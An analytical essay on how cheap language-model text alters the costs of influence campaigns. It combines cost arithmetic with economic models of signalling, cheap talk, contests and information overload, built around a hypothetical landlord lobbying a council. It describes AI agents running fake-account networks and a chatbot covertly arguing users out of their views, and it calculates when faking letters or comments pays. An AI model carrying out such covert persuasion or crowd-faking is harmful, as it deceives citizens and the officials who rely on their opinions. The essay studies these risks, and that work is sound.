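# How cheap AI persuasion at scale changes the economics of public opinion

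## What influence consists of and what each part costs

Public opinion is the distribution of views that a population holds on matters of common concern. Governments, parties, companies and campaign groups spend money to change it, mostly openly, through advertisements, leaflets and canvassers. An influence operation, by contrast, is a coordinated campaign to shape opinion that conceals who is behind it. Influence-for-hire firms run such operations for paying clients. These firms and others running such operations use an influence market, where people buy and sell social media accounts, followers, likes, comments and whole campaigns.

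Until recently, people had to write all the text for an influence campaign. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write a passable comment for a small fraction of a cent. How much cheaper this makes a campaign depends on how much of its cost was writing, which ranges from almost none to nearly all.

### One campaign, stage by stage

A hypothetical company that rents out holiday flats wants a city council to drop a planned cap on short lets, so it hires a firm to turn residents against the cap.

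The firm first needs sockpuppets, accounts that it controls but that pose as independent people (here, residents). *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides online operations of every sort, from election interference to the sale of fake sunglasses, into ten steps, the first of which is acquiring assets such as these accounts. An operation needs at least an internet address, and probably an email address or phone number to pass a platform's checks. Other assets include SIM cards, bank accounts and office buildings. Most of these cost money, but a phone number also serves as evidence of identity, which platforms ask for because people do not usually have dozens of numbers. Someone then has to make each account look like a real person's by adding a photograph, a history and some opinions, which takes labour.

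Then comes content, the posts and comments themselves, which before language models meant labour and little else.

The posts need engagement, which means the likes, views, shares, comments and follows that a post or account collects. Engagement is fake when it does not come from people acting on their own behalf. Nimmo and Hutchins use "engagement" differently, for any attempt to interact with outsiders, answered or not. The Chinese network known as Spamouflage made many such attempts, but its posts typically drew no response from outside the network. A fake like takes a click and the use of an account. A fake reply used to take a writer a minute or more, and arguing with a sceptical stranger could take a whole evening.

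Reach is the number of people whose screens show the message. The firm needs money or access to get it, and can buy advertisements or pay someone who already has an audience. Platforms restrict mass posting by limiting group sizes and using software to detect bots. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) describes how political campaigns get around these barriers by hiring influencers, paying content farms for posts, and messaging voters directly on encrypted apps.

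A message on a screen still has to get attention, which no seller can guarantee. The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that information uses up its recipients' attention, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. *Attentional DoS* (2026) applies this point to a trick on X. A user can repost something, undo the repost and repost it again as often as they like, and each round puts the same post back into followers' timelines. The trick requires no new content, but it takes up places in the timeline that other posts would have had. The paper therefore treats attention as a finite resource that one person's use denies to others.

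Some of those who read the message change their minds. The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) complain that almost all research on persuasion by language models measures only acceptance, among subjects to whom the experimenters have already shown the text.

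The client, however, is paying for a council vote, so changing people's minds matters to it only if that changes the decision. Councillors seldom survey the city before they vote. They judge what residents think from their inboxes and the comments under the local paper's story.

### Arguing with people and faking a crowd

So the firm can sell messages that argue with residents about the cap. Or it can leave residents' opinions alone and manufacture apparent popularity, the visible counts, comments and replies from which people infer what others think. The two products are easy to confuse because one comment can serve as both. A reader may weigh its reasons, or merely notice that it is the fortieth complaint in a row.

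Arguments and fake crowds need different inputs. A single account can persuade a million people with one good argument if they all see it. A fake crowd needs many accounts that look like separate people, but what they write matters much less, as long as the comments don't all match. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) notes that copied text has often given operations away. A language model can easily produce a thousand differently worded versions of one complaint. A firm that wants to argue its case can use the same model to answer every resident individually.

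A fake crowd can also influence a decision without changing the public's mind. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University about their study of Storm-1516, a Russian operation. Its operators invented stories about Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy's extravagance and had influencers on X spread them to communities inclined to believe them. The researchers followed 11 stories, most of them easy to trace because they contained a word that nobody had previously used alongside his name, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for an average of about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy on X. Linvill thinks the operators want to change what people talk about, because policymakers may mistake that talk for public opinion.

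That last step is an interpretation, because the study measures a share of conversation, and a count of posts containing "yacht" will include some that mock the story. But the study shows why a campaign can be worth paying for even if a survey of voters would find no effect.

### The cost of one changed mind

For the firm that argues, the arithmetic is short. Exposure cost is what it costs to get a message in front of a person who attends to it. Production cost is what it costs to make the message, and for the present purpose it has to be spread over the people reached: a text that costs $1,000 and reaches a million people costs a tenth of a cent per person, while a conversation conducted with one person falls on that person alone. The persuasion effect is the change in support that the message causes, in percentage points against a control group that did not receive it. If the firm reaches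 N people, it spends N × (exposure cost + production cost) and changes N × (persuasion effect) minds. N cancels, which leaves

**cost per changed mind = (exposure cost + production cost per person reached) ÷ persuasion effect**

with the effect written as a fraction, so that one percentage point is 0.01. The "changed minds" are net: a resident whom the message annoys into supporting the cap cancels one whom it wins over.

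Suppose first that our firm runs an advertisement. It pays writers $1,000 and spends $40,000 on showing the ad to a million people. Support for the cap among them falls by 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 people, so each changed mind costs $41. If a language model cuts the writing bill a hundredfold, to $10, each changed mind costs $40.01, a saving of only about 2%.

Suppose instead that the firm's staff argue with residents one at a time in a neighbourhood forum, where finding each person costs only 2 cents. Each conversation takes ten minutes of a worker paid $12 an hour, or $2. Conversation persuades better than an advertisement, and we can suppose it shifts opinion by 2 percentage points. Each changed mind then costs $2.02 ÷ 0.02, or $101, so a sensible client would buy the advertisement. If the cost of producing the conversation falls a hundredfold, to 2 cents, each changed mind costs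 $2. Conversation then costs a twentieth as much as advertising, instead of more than twice as much.

A hundredfold fall in production cost cuts production spending by 99% and leaves other costs unchanged. If production was 2% of the total, the saving is about 2%. Even if the text were free, the cost per person persuaded could not fall below the exposure cost per person divided by the persuasion effect.

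The second example depends heavily on the assumed 2 cents. When Chen and colleagues advertised on Facebook's parent company Meta for people willing to talk politics with a chatbot, they spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, about $3.63 each. Running the model added around 5 cents. If $3.63 replaces the 2 cents in the invented forum, the hundredfold fall in production cost lowers the cost of changing one mind from about $280 to about $180, a drop of just over a third. Their figure for conventional video advertising, $100 per persuaded voter, excludes production and comes from dividing 5 cents of exposure by an effect of 0.05 percentage points.

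A great deal therefore turns on whether people have to be paid for, or lured, into the conversation, or are already there.

### What can approach zero

Of the costs of persuasion, only the marginal cost of text is approaching zero. This is the cost of one more comment or conversation once the operation is running. The operator also pays fixed costs once, regardless of volume, for choosing and adapting a model, training staff, and building the software that posts.

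For a human writer, the marginal cost of a post is the hourly wage divided by the number of posts per hour. Using job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms ($1.41 to $9.53 an hour, 5 to 25 posts), Musser estimated an average of $0.44 a post, with a range of $0.06 to $1.91. For a model, the marginal cost is the computing cost of generating the text, called inference cost, which Musser estimated in 2023 at about a cent.

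The saving was smaller than those two figures suggest, because Musser expected most operators to keep a person in the loop who would read each output and discard the bad ones. The cost of a usable post is then

(w ÷ αL + IC) ÷ p

where w is the wage, L the number of posts a person can write in an hour, α how many times faster reviewing is than writing, IC the inference cost, and p the share of outputs good enough to use. Take the middle of Musser's ranges ($5.47, 15 posts, six times faster, one cent) and let three outputs in four be usable. A post costs a little over 9 cents, against 36 cents for one written by hand. If inference were free it would still cost about 8 cents. Nearly all of what remains is the reviewer's time, so cheaper computing hardly helps an operator who insists on reading everything.

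Computing has become far cheaper since. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the price of tokens (the words and fragments of words by which providers charge) fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, with prices for the cheapest class of models halving every 1.1 years. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has fallen faster. The research group Epoch AI measured declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, in data that end in early 2025. Prices were still falling in July 2026, when OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI lists the successor, gpt-6-luna, at $0.10 and $0.50.

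At those rates, a 40-token comment generated from a 500-token instruction costs 0.007 cents. Musser cites an estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. Writing them would cost nearly $200 million at Musser's average for human writers. It would cost about $31,000 with gpt-6-luna if nobody read the comments before they were posted.

That condition is ceasing to hold. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times report that relies partly on unnamed US officials, describes campaigns in which hundreds of AI agents (models that operate software by themselves) opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with posts, with very little human involvement. The campaigns were crude, but they suggest that AI can take over the work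 of opening accounts and maintaining personas, as it can the work of writing. The platforms' demands for phone numbers and other proof of identity are a separate expense, whether an agent or a person opens the account.

There is no comparable reason for the cost of exposure to fall. A city's residents have only so many waking hours, and if cheap text leads more campaigns to compete for them, exposure may become more expensive. Chen and colleagues note that advertising prices already tend to rise as an election approaches and several campaigns bid for the same viewers.

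The divisor can shrink too. In the experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), people used a chatbot that argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. The persuader didn't need to buy exposure, because the participants were already talking to the chatbot, and producing the arguments cost next to nothing. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 51st. One likely reason is that people rarely came to talk about basic income. Sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open debate on the subject. Models can argue well when someone wants to argue, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found them more persuasive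 than human experts.

DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still an open question whether the campaigns move public opinion. A more precise question is which stage limits a campaign now that writing is almost free. If the limit is accounts that pass for people, their price should hold up while the price of comments falls. If it is exposure, campaigns that adopt language models should spend a larger share of their budgets on advertising and influencers, without spending much less overall. If people are hard to persuade, even campaigns with free text and a captive audience should get small results, as the basic income chatbot did.

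## Theory: what a signal is worth when anyone can send it

A councillor who receives forty complaints about a cap on short-term lets learns something from them only if that many would have been less likely had residents not minded the cap. When complaints took effort to write, that was a reasonable assumption, because few people spend an evening on something they don't care about. Economists call an act like this a costly signal. It carries information because it is harder, or less rewarding, for people who lack the quality it signals. Starting with a paper about hiring, economists have worked out fairly exactly when such signals work, and the conditions depend less on how hard the signal is to send than one might expect.

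### The wrong sender has to pay more

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. The employer can see some attributes that applicants cannot change, such as age, and others that they can acquire at a cost, such as education. Spence uses the word "signals" only for the second kind.

In Spence's numerical example, a Group I worker is worth 1 to the employer and a Group II worker is worth 2. An amount y of education costs a Group I worker y, counting money, time and strain, but costs a Group II worker only y/2. Education makes neither group more productive. The employer believes that anyone with at least some level y* of education is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and pays accordingly, so every worker chooses either 0 or y*. Group I workers choose 0 if 1 > 2 − y*, or y* > 1. Group II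 workers choose y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, or y* < 2. For any y* between 1 and 2, the workers' choices therefore confirm the employer's belief, and the employer can infer each applicant's productivity from their education.

This is a separating equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by acting differently while the others carry on as they are. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) calls an equilibrium separating when each type of sender sends a different signal. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing from it.

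The same job market can also pool. Let q be the share of Group I in the population, so that the average worker is worth 2 − q. Suppose the employer pays that average to anyone with y* and only 1 to anyone without it. If y* is below 1 − q, both groups acquire it, because the employer would take anyone without it for a Group I worker. The job then has a stable entry requirement that everybody meets, so the employer can't use it to tell the groups apart.

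Education can separate the two groups only if it costs Group I more. If both groups paid y, any level worth reaching for one would be worth reaching for the other. The difference in cost is not enough by itself, though. Spence points out that if education came only in lumps of one and three units, one unit would not distinguish Group II from Group I, and three would cost Group II too much to be worth it.

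The general level of cost, on the other hand, hardly matters. If a unit of education costs Group I an amount a and Group II a smaller amount b, then y* has to lie between 1/a and 1/b. If education becomes a hundred times cheaper for everyone, the range moves from between 1 and 2 to between 100 and 200. Group II workers can then study a hundred times as much, spend the same as before, and still stand out, so a cheaper signal can lead to more signalling.

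A signal can fail to separate strong senders from weak ones if it has a maximum or if a tool helps weak senders more. Sobel notes that when signals have a maximum, the lowest types may still separate while the higher types all send the maximum. Letters to a legislator have such a limit, since a resident who cares twice as much is still one resident. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models job applicants who can buy AI help with their writing, and assumes that it saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones. A weaker applicant with AI can then write a better letter with less effort than a stronger one who writes unaided. Either everyone submits the same letter, or the strong applicants write letters so much better that it isn't worth the effort for weaker ones to imitate them. In the second case, the extra work can outweigh all the effort that the tool saves.

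### Counting letters

An employer reads a signal to judge its sender, but a politician counts protesters or letters to learn about the whole public. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann 1993) asks what a political leader can infer from turnout when taking part is a burden and each citizen could leave it to others. Some extremists turn out whatever they know, to push the leader their way, while others stay home in the hope that the leader will decide in ignorance. Moderates who hardly mind which policy wins don't bother to take part. Only moderates who care enough to act, and whose action depends on what they know, add information. The leader adjusts the turnout figure to allow for extremists and changes policy if the estimated number of these activist moderates passes a threshold.

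To discount for extremists, a leader needs a fair idea of how many there are. A hired crowd can be any size its client will pay for, so the leader has no usual number to subtract.

A small example shows how much a signal's value depends on the price of faking it. An issue has a one-half probability of mattering to the public. If it matters, 100 people write to their legislator about it, and otherwise 10 do. Making the legislator certain that the issue matters is worth $200 to an interested party, and making the legislator less sure of it is worth proportionally less. If only 10 people write, the party has to fake 90 letters to bring the total to 100.

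At $5 a letter, the fakes would cost $450, more than the party could gain, so it sends none and the legislator can trust the count. At one cent a letter, they cost 90 cents, so the party sends them whenever the issue doesn't matter. The legislator then receives 100 letters in every case, and their belief stays at one half. Faking still pays even though the legislator knows the party does this, because without the fakes only 10 letters would arrive and the legislator would be certain that the issue didn't matter. Raising the belief from zero to one half is worth $100 to the party.

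At prices in between, the party fakes some of the time, just often enough that its gain from the legislator's remaining trust equals the cost of the fakes.

| Price of a fake letter | Cost of 90 fakes | How often the party fakes when the issue doesn't matter | Legislator's belief that the issue matters, after 100 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $450 | never | 100% |
| $1.50 | $135 | about 48% of the time | 67.5% |
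| 1 cent | 90 cents | always | 50% |

The count is perfectly good at any price above $2.22 ($200 divided by 90) and worthless at any price below $1.11, so a fall from $5 to $2.50, or from one cent to zero, does not make it less useful.

The result changes somewhat if the legislator acts only when at least two-thirds sure that the letters are genuine. If the party always faked, 100 letters would never persuade the legislator, and faking them wouldn't be worth even 90 cents. In equilibrium, the party fakes half the time, which leaves the legislator exactly two-thirds sure when a full postbag of 100 letters arrives, and the legislator acts on only a fraction of full postbags. The party must just break even on faking, so that fraction equals the cost of the fakes divided by $200. At $1.50 a letter, the legislator acts on 67.5% of full postbags, and at one cent, on fewer than one in 200. Genuine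 letters are ignored just as often, because the legislator can't tell which postbags are genuine.

Language models may not be what makes faking letters worthwhile. Musser estimated that a post by a hired Russian writer cost 44 cents on average. At that rate, 90 letters cost about $40, so this party would have faked them long before ChatGPT. Cheap text matters for campaigns that would have been too expensive with human writers. At the same rate, 100,000 comments cost $44,000, while a model can write them for about $7. Anyone with more than $44,000 at stake could already afford to pay human writers, so if writing were the only expense, the newcomers would be those with less at stake, such as a single landlord or a small trade association.

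### Who loses

The legislator is the most obvious loser, because they always judge correctly whether the issue matters when the count is trustworthy but do no better than a coin toss when it is worthless.

The hundred people who do care lose as well. Their letters used to raise the legislator's belief from one half to certainty, and now they don't change it. But they can't stop writing, because a legislator who received 10 letters would conclude that nobody minded. Like Spence's workers when everyone has the diploma, they must meet a requirement that no longer sets them apart. Honest senders can even fare worse than receivers. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) simulated a freelancing market in which written applications no longer signalled ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The employers still came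 out ahead, by less than 1%, because lower wages more than made up for the weaker hires.

Losing a signal can also leave people better off. When Spence's two groups are equally large, all workers would be better off if education stopped working as a signal. Everyone would earn 1.5 without signalling. With it, Group I earns 1 and Group II earns 2 − y*/2, which is less than 1.5 for any y* that separates them. Vaccari similarly finds that AI help can leave society better off even when it hides who is able, if it saves enough effort.

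That consolation is weaker for public opinion. In Spence's example, sorting workers affects only their pay, though Spence grants that in real markets it also helps put the right people in the right jobs. When a legislator misjudges public opinion, the mistake affects everyone the law covers.

### Where the argument for collapse can fail

A message can carry information even if it is free to send, so free text does not by itself ruin letters and comments as evidence. Economists call such messages cheap talk, meaning that they affect people only through the response they get. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant whom a company could put in a demanding or an undemanding job. Suppose she would be bored in the undemanding job if she is able, and overwhelmed in the demanding one if she is not. Then she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the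 company can believe what she tells it. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it either way, she will claim to be able whether or not she is, and the company learns nothing from her claim.

Most cases lie between these. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that a sender who wants to exaggerate somewhat can still inform a receiver, but only vaguely, by reporting which of a few ranges the truth falls in. Suppose noise from holiday flats runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and a resident always wants the councillor to think it is 10 points worse than it is. Precise figures would be useless, since the resident would inflate them. But the words "mild" and "bad" can still inform the councillor if residents use "mild" for noise below 30 and "bad" for anything above. The councillor then guesses 15 on hearing "mild" and 65 on hearing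 "bad". A resident whose noise is at 20 would like the councillor to think 30, and 15 is closer to that than 65, so the resident truthfully says "mild". The dividing line drops as the wish to exaggerate grows, and at 25 points it reaches zero, so every resident says "bad".

Free letters can still inform a legislator whose interests are close to the writers'. But the legislator has to know whose interests the letters represent. When an interested party can pose as a resident with a noise problem, the legislator most needs to learn who is writing.

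*Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019) sets out conditions under which free petitions can also work. In its model, a policy maker adopts a new policy only if confident enough that it is right. Each citizen has an imperfect hint about whether it is right, and wants it adopted if it is more likely right than wrong. A signature makes a difference only when one more would tip the decision, so each citizen has to ask what to believe about the policy in that situation.

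Suppose each hint is correct 60% of the time. If the policy maker needs to be 55% sure, a citizen whose signature would tip the decision and whose hint is unfavourable puts the chance that the policy is right at about 45%, and doesn't sign. Those with favourable hints do sign, so a free petition gathers everything the citizens know. If the policy maker needs to be 70% sure, even the citizen with the unfavourable hint puts the chance at about 61% and signs. Everybody then signs, and the policy maker learns nothing from the count. A cost of signing helps in this case, because people with favourable hints will accept a higher cost than the others. Battaglini's *Public Protests and Policy Making* (2017) had earlier examined the limits of petitions for conveying what citizens know.

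Forgery adds a danger that has little to do with cost. Ekmekci and Lauermann's model includes activists who turn out in unpredictable numbers regardless of what they know, and they mention that senators already worry about automated calls to their offices. As this noise grows, the policy maker responds less to turnout, so informed citizens have less reason to take part, and turnout becomes even less informative. Past a certain level of noise, informative turnout can vanish abruptly. Forged signatures in unpredictable numbers would presumably have the same effect, so a modest increase in forgery might end honest petitioning on an issue.

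Penalties for lying can also keep a message credible when it costs almost nothing to send, a possibility the argument for collapse leaves out. Hanging a framed diploma on a surgery wall costs next to nothing, and patients can still trust it, as Sobel observes, because a doctor who forged one would face heavy penalties. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models senders who may claim anything but are deterred more strongly the further they stray from the truth, by audits, the work of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying. In the model, almost everyone exaggerates, and receivers allow for it. When the deterrents are very strong, claims come close to the truth, and as they weaken, more and more senders make the same extravagant claims.

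In the letters example, an expected penalty of about $2.21 per fake, such as a 1% chance of a $221 fine, would stop the party even if each letter cost only one cent, and better language models would not change that amount. But a fine deters only people a court can reach, which excludes those behind the Iranian and Chinese campaigns that the New York Times described. People's dislike of lying may also restrain forgery less than it did, because one willing person can now forge ninety letters in ninety styles, which used to take several.

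Finally, an argument based only on the cost of text leaves out the cost of a signatory, which every forged letter needs. If each name and address that could pass for a constituent's costs $3, ninety fakes cost $270 even when the writing is free, and the legislator's count of letters is as reliable as it was before.

An address also meets Spence's condition much better than prose does, because a real resident already has one, while a forger must buy, steal or invent it. Writing never gave honest citizens that advantage. A citizen may spend $5 worth of an evening on a letter that a hired writer would produce for 44 cents. Letters were still informative because people who didn't care had no reason to write, and nobody found it worthwhile to pay for substitutes.

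A forger can reuse a fake identity, unlike a letter. If a $3 identity is used on ten issues, it costs 30 cents a letter, ninety fake letters come to about $28, and the count is worthless again. Language models probably encourage this reuse, since they can give one invented resident a plausible opinion on every bill before the council. Whether the cost has moved from text to identity or mostly disappeared therefore depends on the price of an identity and how often a forger can reuse it before somebody notices.

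### What the evidence should look like

Where identities are easy to obtain and penalties are unlikely, people and institutions should receive more messages, with the largest increase on subjects few people used to write about. In the example, only the quiet issue gets more messages. The gap in volume between busy and quiet subjects should therefore narrow, which is a better test than total volume, because total volume can also rise for innocent reasons. Some of Lohmann's nearly indifferent moderates may start writing once a model does the work, and they are real people with real but mild opinions.

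Each message should also carry less weight, so one more letter, or a better-written one, should move the reader less than before. If volume rises and the weight doesn't fall, either the new messages are mostly genuine or readers haven't caught on. How fast they catch on should depend on how soon they learn the truth. In Spence's model, the employer corrects mistaken beliefs after seeing each new worker's output. A legislator may never find out whether residents really minded the cap, so fakes could stay effective for longer in politics than in hiring.

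Receivers should then turn to evidence that is still relatively hard to fake. The strong applicants in Vaccari's model rely first on what he calls hard signals, such as a supervised work trial, and fall back on polished writing only when the employer has no room for more trials. At some levels, adding room for trials leads the company selling AI help to switch from serving strong applicants to serving weak ones, and the employer ends up knowing less. For a legislator, the nearest thing to a work trial is a meeting in person or a call from a constituent the office already knows. If legislators come to rely on those, the opinions that reach them should tilt towards people with the time to turn up.

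## Theory: competition between persuaders when persuasion gets cheap

In the letters example, the legislator heard from one interested party, which had no opponent. But most issues that people would fake letters about have at least two sides, and a tool that cuts one side's costs usually cuts the other's too. Economists have modeled this kind of competition, mostly with lawsuits, junk mail and party advertising in mind, and their models differ on who gains when messages get cheaper.

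### Two sides facing the same price

Suppose a landlord will lose $1,000 if the council caps short lets, and a hotelier will gain $1,000. Both pay for posts in the local forums. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys models of rivals who spend effort to win a prize, and opens with two parties buying advertising. The usual assumption, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, is that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the landlord sends x posts and the hotelier y, the landlord wins with probability x/(x + y). Let V be the prize and c the cost of a post, the same for both. The landlord's expected gain is

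V · x/(x + y) − c · x

One more post raises the landlord's chance by y/(x + y)², so the landlord keeps posting until V · y/(x + y)² = c. The hotelier stops when V · x/(x + y)² = c. Both conditions can hold only if x = y, and then V/(4x) = c, or

**x = V/(4c)**

Each side spends c · x = V/4, which is $250 whatever a post costs. At 44 cents a post, Musser's average for a hired writer, that buys 568 posts. At 0.007 cents, the cost of a comment from a cheap language model, it buys about 3.6 million. Cheaper text leads both sides to post more, but it saves neither of them money and leaves the landlord's chance at 50%. If both stopped, each would keep an even chance and save $250, but whoever stopped alone would lose.

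Unlike a lower cost per post, a lower setup cost draws in more rivals, who together spend more on posts. With n rivals who all want different things, each spends (n − 1)V/n² on posts and is left with V/n² on average, before setup costs. Say that several charities want the same $1,000 grant. If setting up a campaign costs $250, two of them can break even, and they spend $500 between them on posts. If it costs $10, ten can, and they spend $900. In a vote with two outcomes, however, Corchón shows that if every post costs the same, ten landlords on one side together send no more than one would, since each leaves the work to the others.

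Under the share formula, a single post is certain to win if there are no others. But a real forum already contains posts by people who mean them. Suppose there are 1,000 such genuine posts on each side and the formula counts them too. Each side then wants a total of V/(4c) posts, including the genuine ones, so it pays for more only if that number exceeds 1,000, which happens only when a post costs less than 25 cents. At 44 cents, the landlord and the hotelier buy no posts, and every post in the forum is genuine. At 0.007 cents, fewer than one post in 3,500 is genuine. The odds are even in both cases, so someone who looked only at who won would not notice the difference.

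Other economists let the odds depend on the size of a side's lead in effort instead of its share of the total. Under that rule, too, a fall in price can start a contest that nobody would have entered before. Corchón objects that the rule gives different odds if one measures effort in cents instead of dollars.

### A head start

Now let a post cost the landlord c_x and the hotelier c_y. Dividing one stopping condition by the other gives c_x · x = c_y · y. The two sides still spend the same amount, so the one with cheaper posts sends more of them, and the landlord's chance of winning is

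**c_y / (c_x + c_y)**

If the landlord pays a quarter of what the hotelier pays for the same amount of persuasion, the landlord wins 80% of the time, and each side spends $160 instead of $250. If both prices then fall a hundredfold, the landlord still wins 80% of the time, but if the hotelier gets the landlord's tool, the landlord's chance returns to 50%. In this model, the outcome depends heavily on who gets a cheap tool first or has the better one, and hardly at all on how cheap persuasion is in general.

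A bigger stake has the same effect as a lower cost. A developer with ten times as much to gain as the residents have to lose wins ten times out of eleven, whatever persuasion costs. Cheap text might still help residents who could not otherwise afford a campaign. The model leaves out this case because it assumes everyone can spend as much as is worth spending.

A head start in writing is worth more when writing makes up more of a campaign's cost. The table applies the formula to the campaigns in the first section, assuming one side uses a language model and the other still pays people to write.

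| Campaign | Cost per person reached, with human writers | Cost with a model | Chance of winning for the side with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 4.1 cents | 4.0 cents | 50.6% |
| Conversation, people found for $3.63 each | $5.63 | $3.65 | 61% |
| Conversation, people found for 2 cents each | $2.02 | 4 cents | 98% |

The 98% depends on the assumption that a side with fifty times as many conversations carries fifty times the weight. Corchón also covers a version that raises each side's effort to a power ε. When ε is below one, doubling the effort less than doubles its weight. With ε = 0.1, the 98% becomes 60%, and two sides with equal costs spend $25 each instead of $250. The basic income chatbot hardly moved anyone in eight weeks, which suggests that ε may well be small.

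A persuader also has to work out what to write. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) describes someone who has a list of facts and looks for a selection that will push a listener's belief above a given level. The facts can't be judged one at a time, because the effect of each depends on the others. Twelve noise complaints about a flat are strong evidence against it, but weaker if eleven came from the same neighbour, and strong again if that neighbour is the only person who lives there all year. Twenty facts allow about a million selections, and forty allow more than a trillion. Wojtowicz proves that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed selection is quick to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. This would explain why persuasion has employed so many clever people, and why listeners accept arguments built from facts they could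 have looked up themselves.

Taken literally, the result also limits what cheap computing can do. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, a persuader who tries every selection can handle only ten more facts. But the proof concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz concedes that cherry-picking is easy in some other cases, such as when each fact simply counts for or against. In practice, the result probably matters most for which side has the advantage. A good argument can be reused on other voters without another search, so a side that reaches many people can spread the cost of finding it. A side with a stronger model may also find arguments that its opponent misses.

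### Messages that nobody reads

In the landlord's contest, each side ends up sending 3.6 million posts about one council vote, and the formula treats them exactly like 568, although no council could read that many. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, starts by observing that receivers become the bottleneck as sending gets cheaper. Senders then overuse a free channel, as fishing boats overfish an open sea, because each message takes attention that another sender would have had.

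Anderson and de Palma (2008) model this in *Information Congestion* with senders who differ in how much they gain from being read. A councillor can't tell what is in a message before opening it, so they open messages at random. If n people write and the councillor reads φ of the messages, each message has a chance φ/n of being read. A person writes if that chance, multiplied by what they would gain from being read, covers the cost of sending.

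Suppose 1,000 people might write to a councillor who reads 100 messages. Being read is worth $1 to the keenest person, and the value falls evenly to nothing for the least keen. If sending a message costs 90 cents, only the keenest 100 people write, and the councillor reads every message. At 10 cents, 500 write, and the councillor reads one in five. When sending is free, all 1,000 write, and the councillor reads one in ten. The average message read is worth 95 cents to its sender when sending costs 90 cents, 75 cents when it costs 10 cents, and 50 cents when it is free. If the council charged the 90 cents and shared the proceeds among all 1,000 people, they would gain $95 in total, compared with $50 when sending is free.

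The councillor may also read less. Anderson and de Palma assume that people open messages until the effort of opening another exceeds the average message's value to them. If the keenest senders also have the most useful things to say, that average falls as less keen senders join in. If the effort of opening each message also rises in proportion to the number opened, a councillor who opens 100 messages when they are worth 95 cents on average opens only about 53 when the average is 50 cents.

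In advertising, it is reasonable to assume that the most eager senders are worth reading, since a seller gains most from buyers who want the product. In politics, the most eager sender may be a company with something to hide. If so, free sending brings in messages from tenants who have small stakes but useful information, so the average message improves and the councillor reads more. Even in the original version, cheaper sending helps everyone as long as the councillor would gladly read more messages than arrive. It does harm only when more messages arrive than the councillor has the attention to read.

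Repetition makes congestion worse. In Anderson and de Palma's *Shouting to be heard in advertising* (2010), senders can send several copies of a message, although reading it a second time adds nothing. If 1,000 people send one message each and the councillor reads 100, everyone has a 10% chance of being read. If one person sends ten, that person's chance rises to 65%. If everyone sends ten, each has a 9.6% chance, slightly lower than when they all sent one, and pays ten times the postage. Nobody repeats as long as a message costs at least a quarter of what the keenest sender would gain from being read. Below that price, the same conditions can produce several stable outcomes, some with many people sending a few messages each and others with fewer people sending more. A higher price can leave almost all the active senders better off, even if the extra money isn't returned to them. A filter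 that blocks copies of the same message would limit repetition without harming other senders, but a language model can word each copy differently.

These results apply to channels that anyone can use, such as inboxes, comment sections and public consultations. A television station limits its advertising breaks because too many would drive viewers away, and a social media company has the same reason to limit what reaches a timeline. On such platforms, cheap content should mainly raise the price of the limited space. Even a modest price doesn't keep unwanted messages out of an open channel. Anderson and de Palma report that Americans threw away 46% of bulk mail unopened when the lowest postal rate for it was about 13 cents.

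Some senders might want the overload. Persson (2013) finds in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* that competition among suppliers of information can leave a decision-maker knowing less, and that a single supplier may cause overload on purpose. The landlord, who wants things to stay as they are, may benefit as much from a councillor too overloaded to study the cap as from one who opposes it.

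### Readers who expect manipulation

The councillor who opens messages at random doesn't consider how many are fake. Readers who do will trust every message less, and a sender who knows this may send fewer fakes even when they are free.

*Troll Farms* (Denter and Ginzburg, 2024) models a sender who replaces some of the genuine messages that voters see with fakes that look the same. Suppose a voter thinks the government is equally likely to be competent or not, and will support it if at least 60% sure that it is competent. Genuine posts are favourable 80% of the time if the government is competent and 20% of the time if it isn't. Trolls replace a share a of all posts with favourable ones. The voter knows a but can't tell which posts are fake. After reading a favourable post, the voter believes the government is competent with probability (0.8 + 0.2a)/(1 + a).

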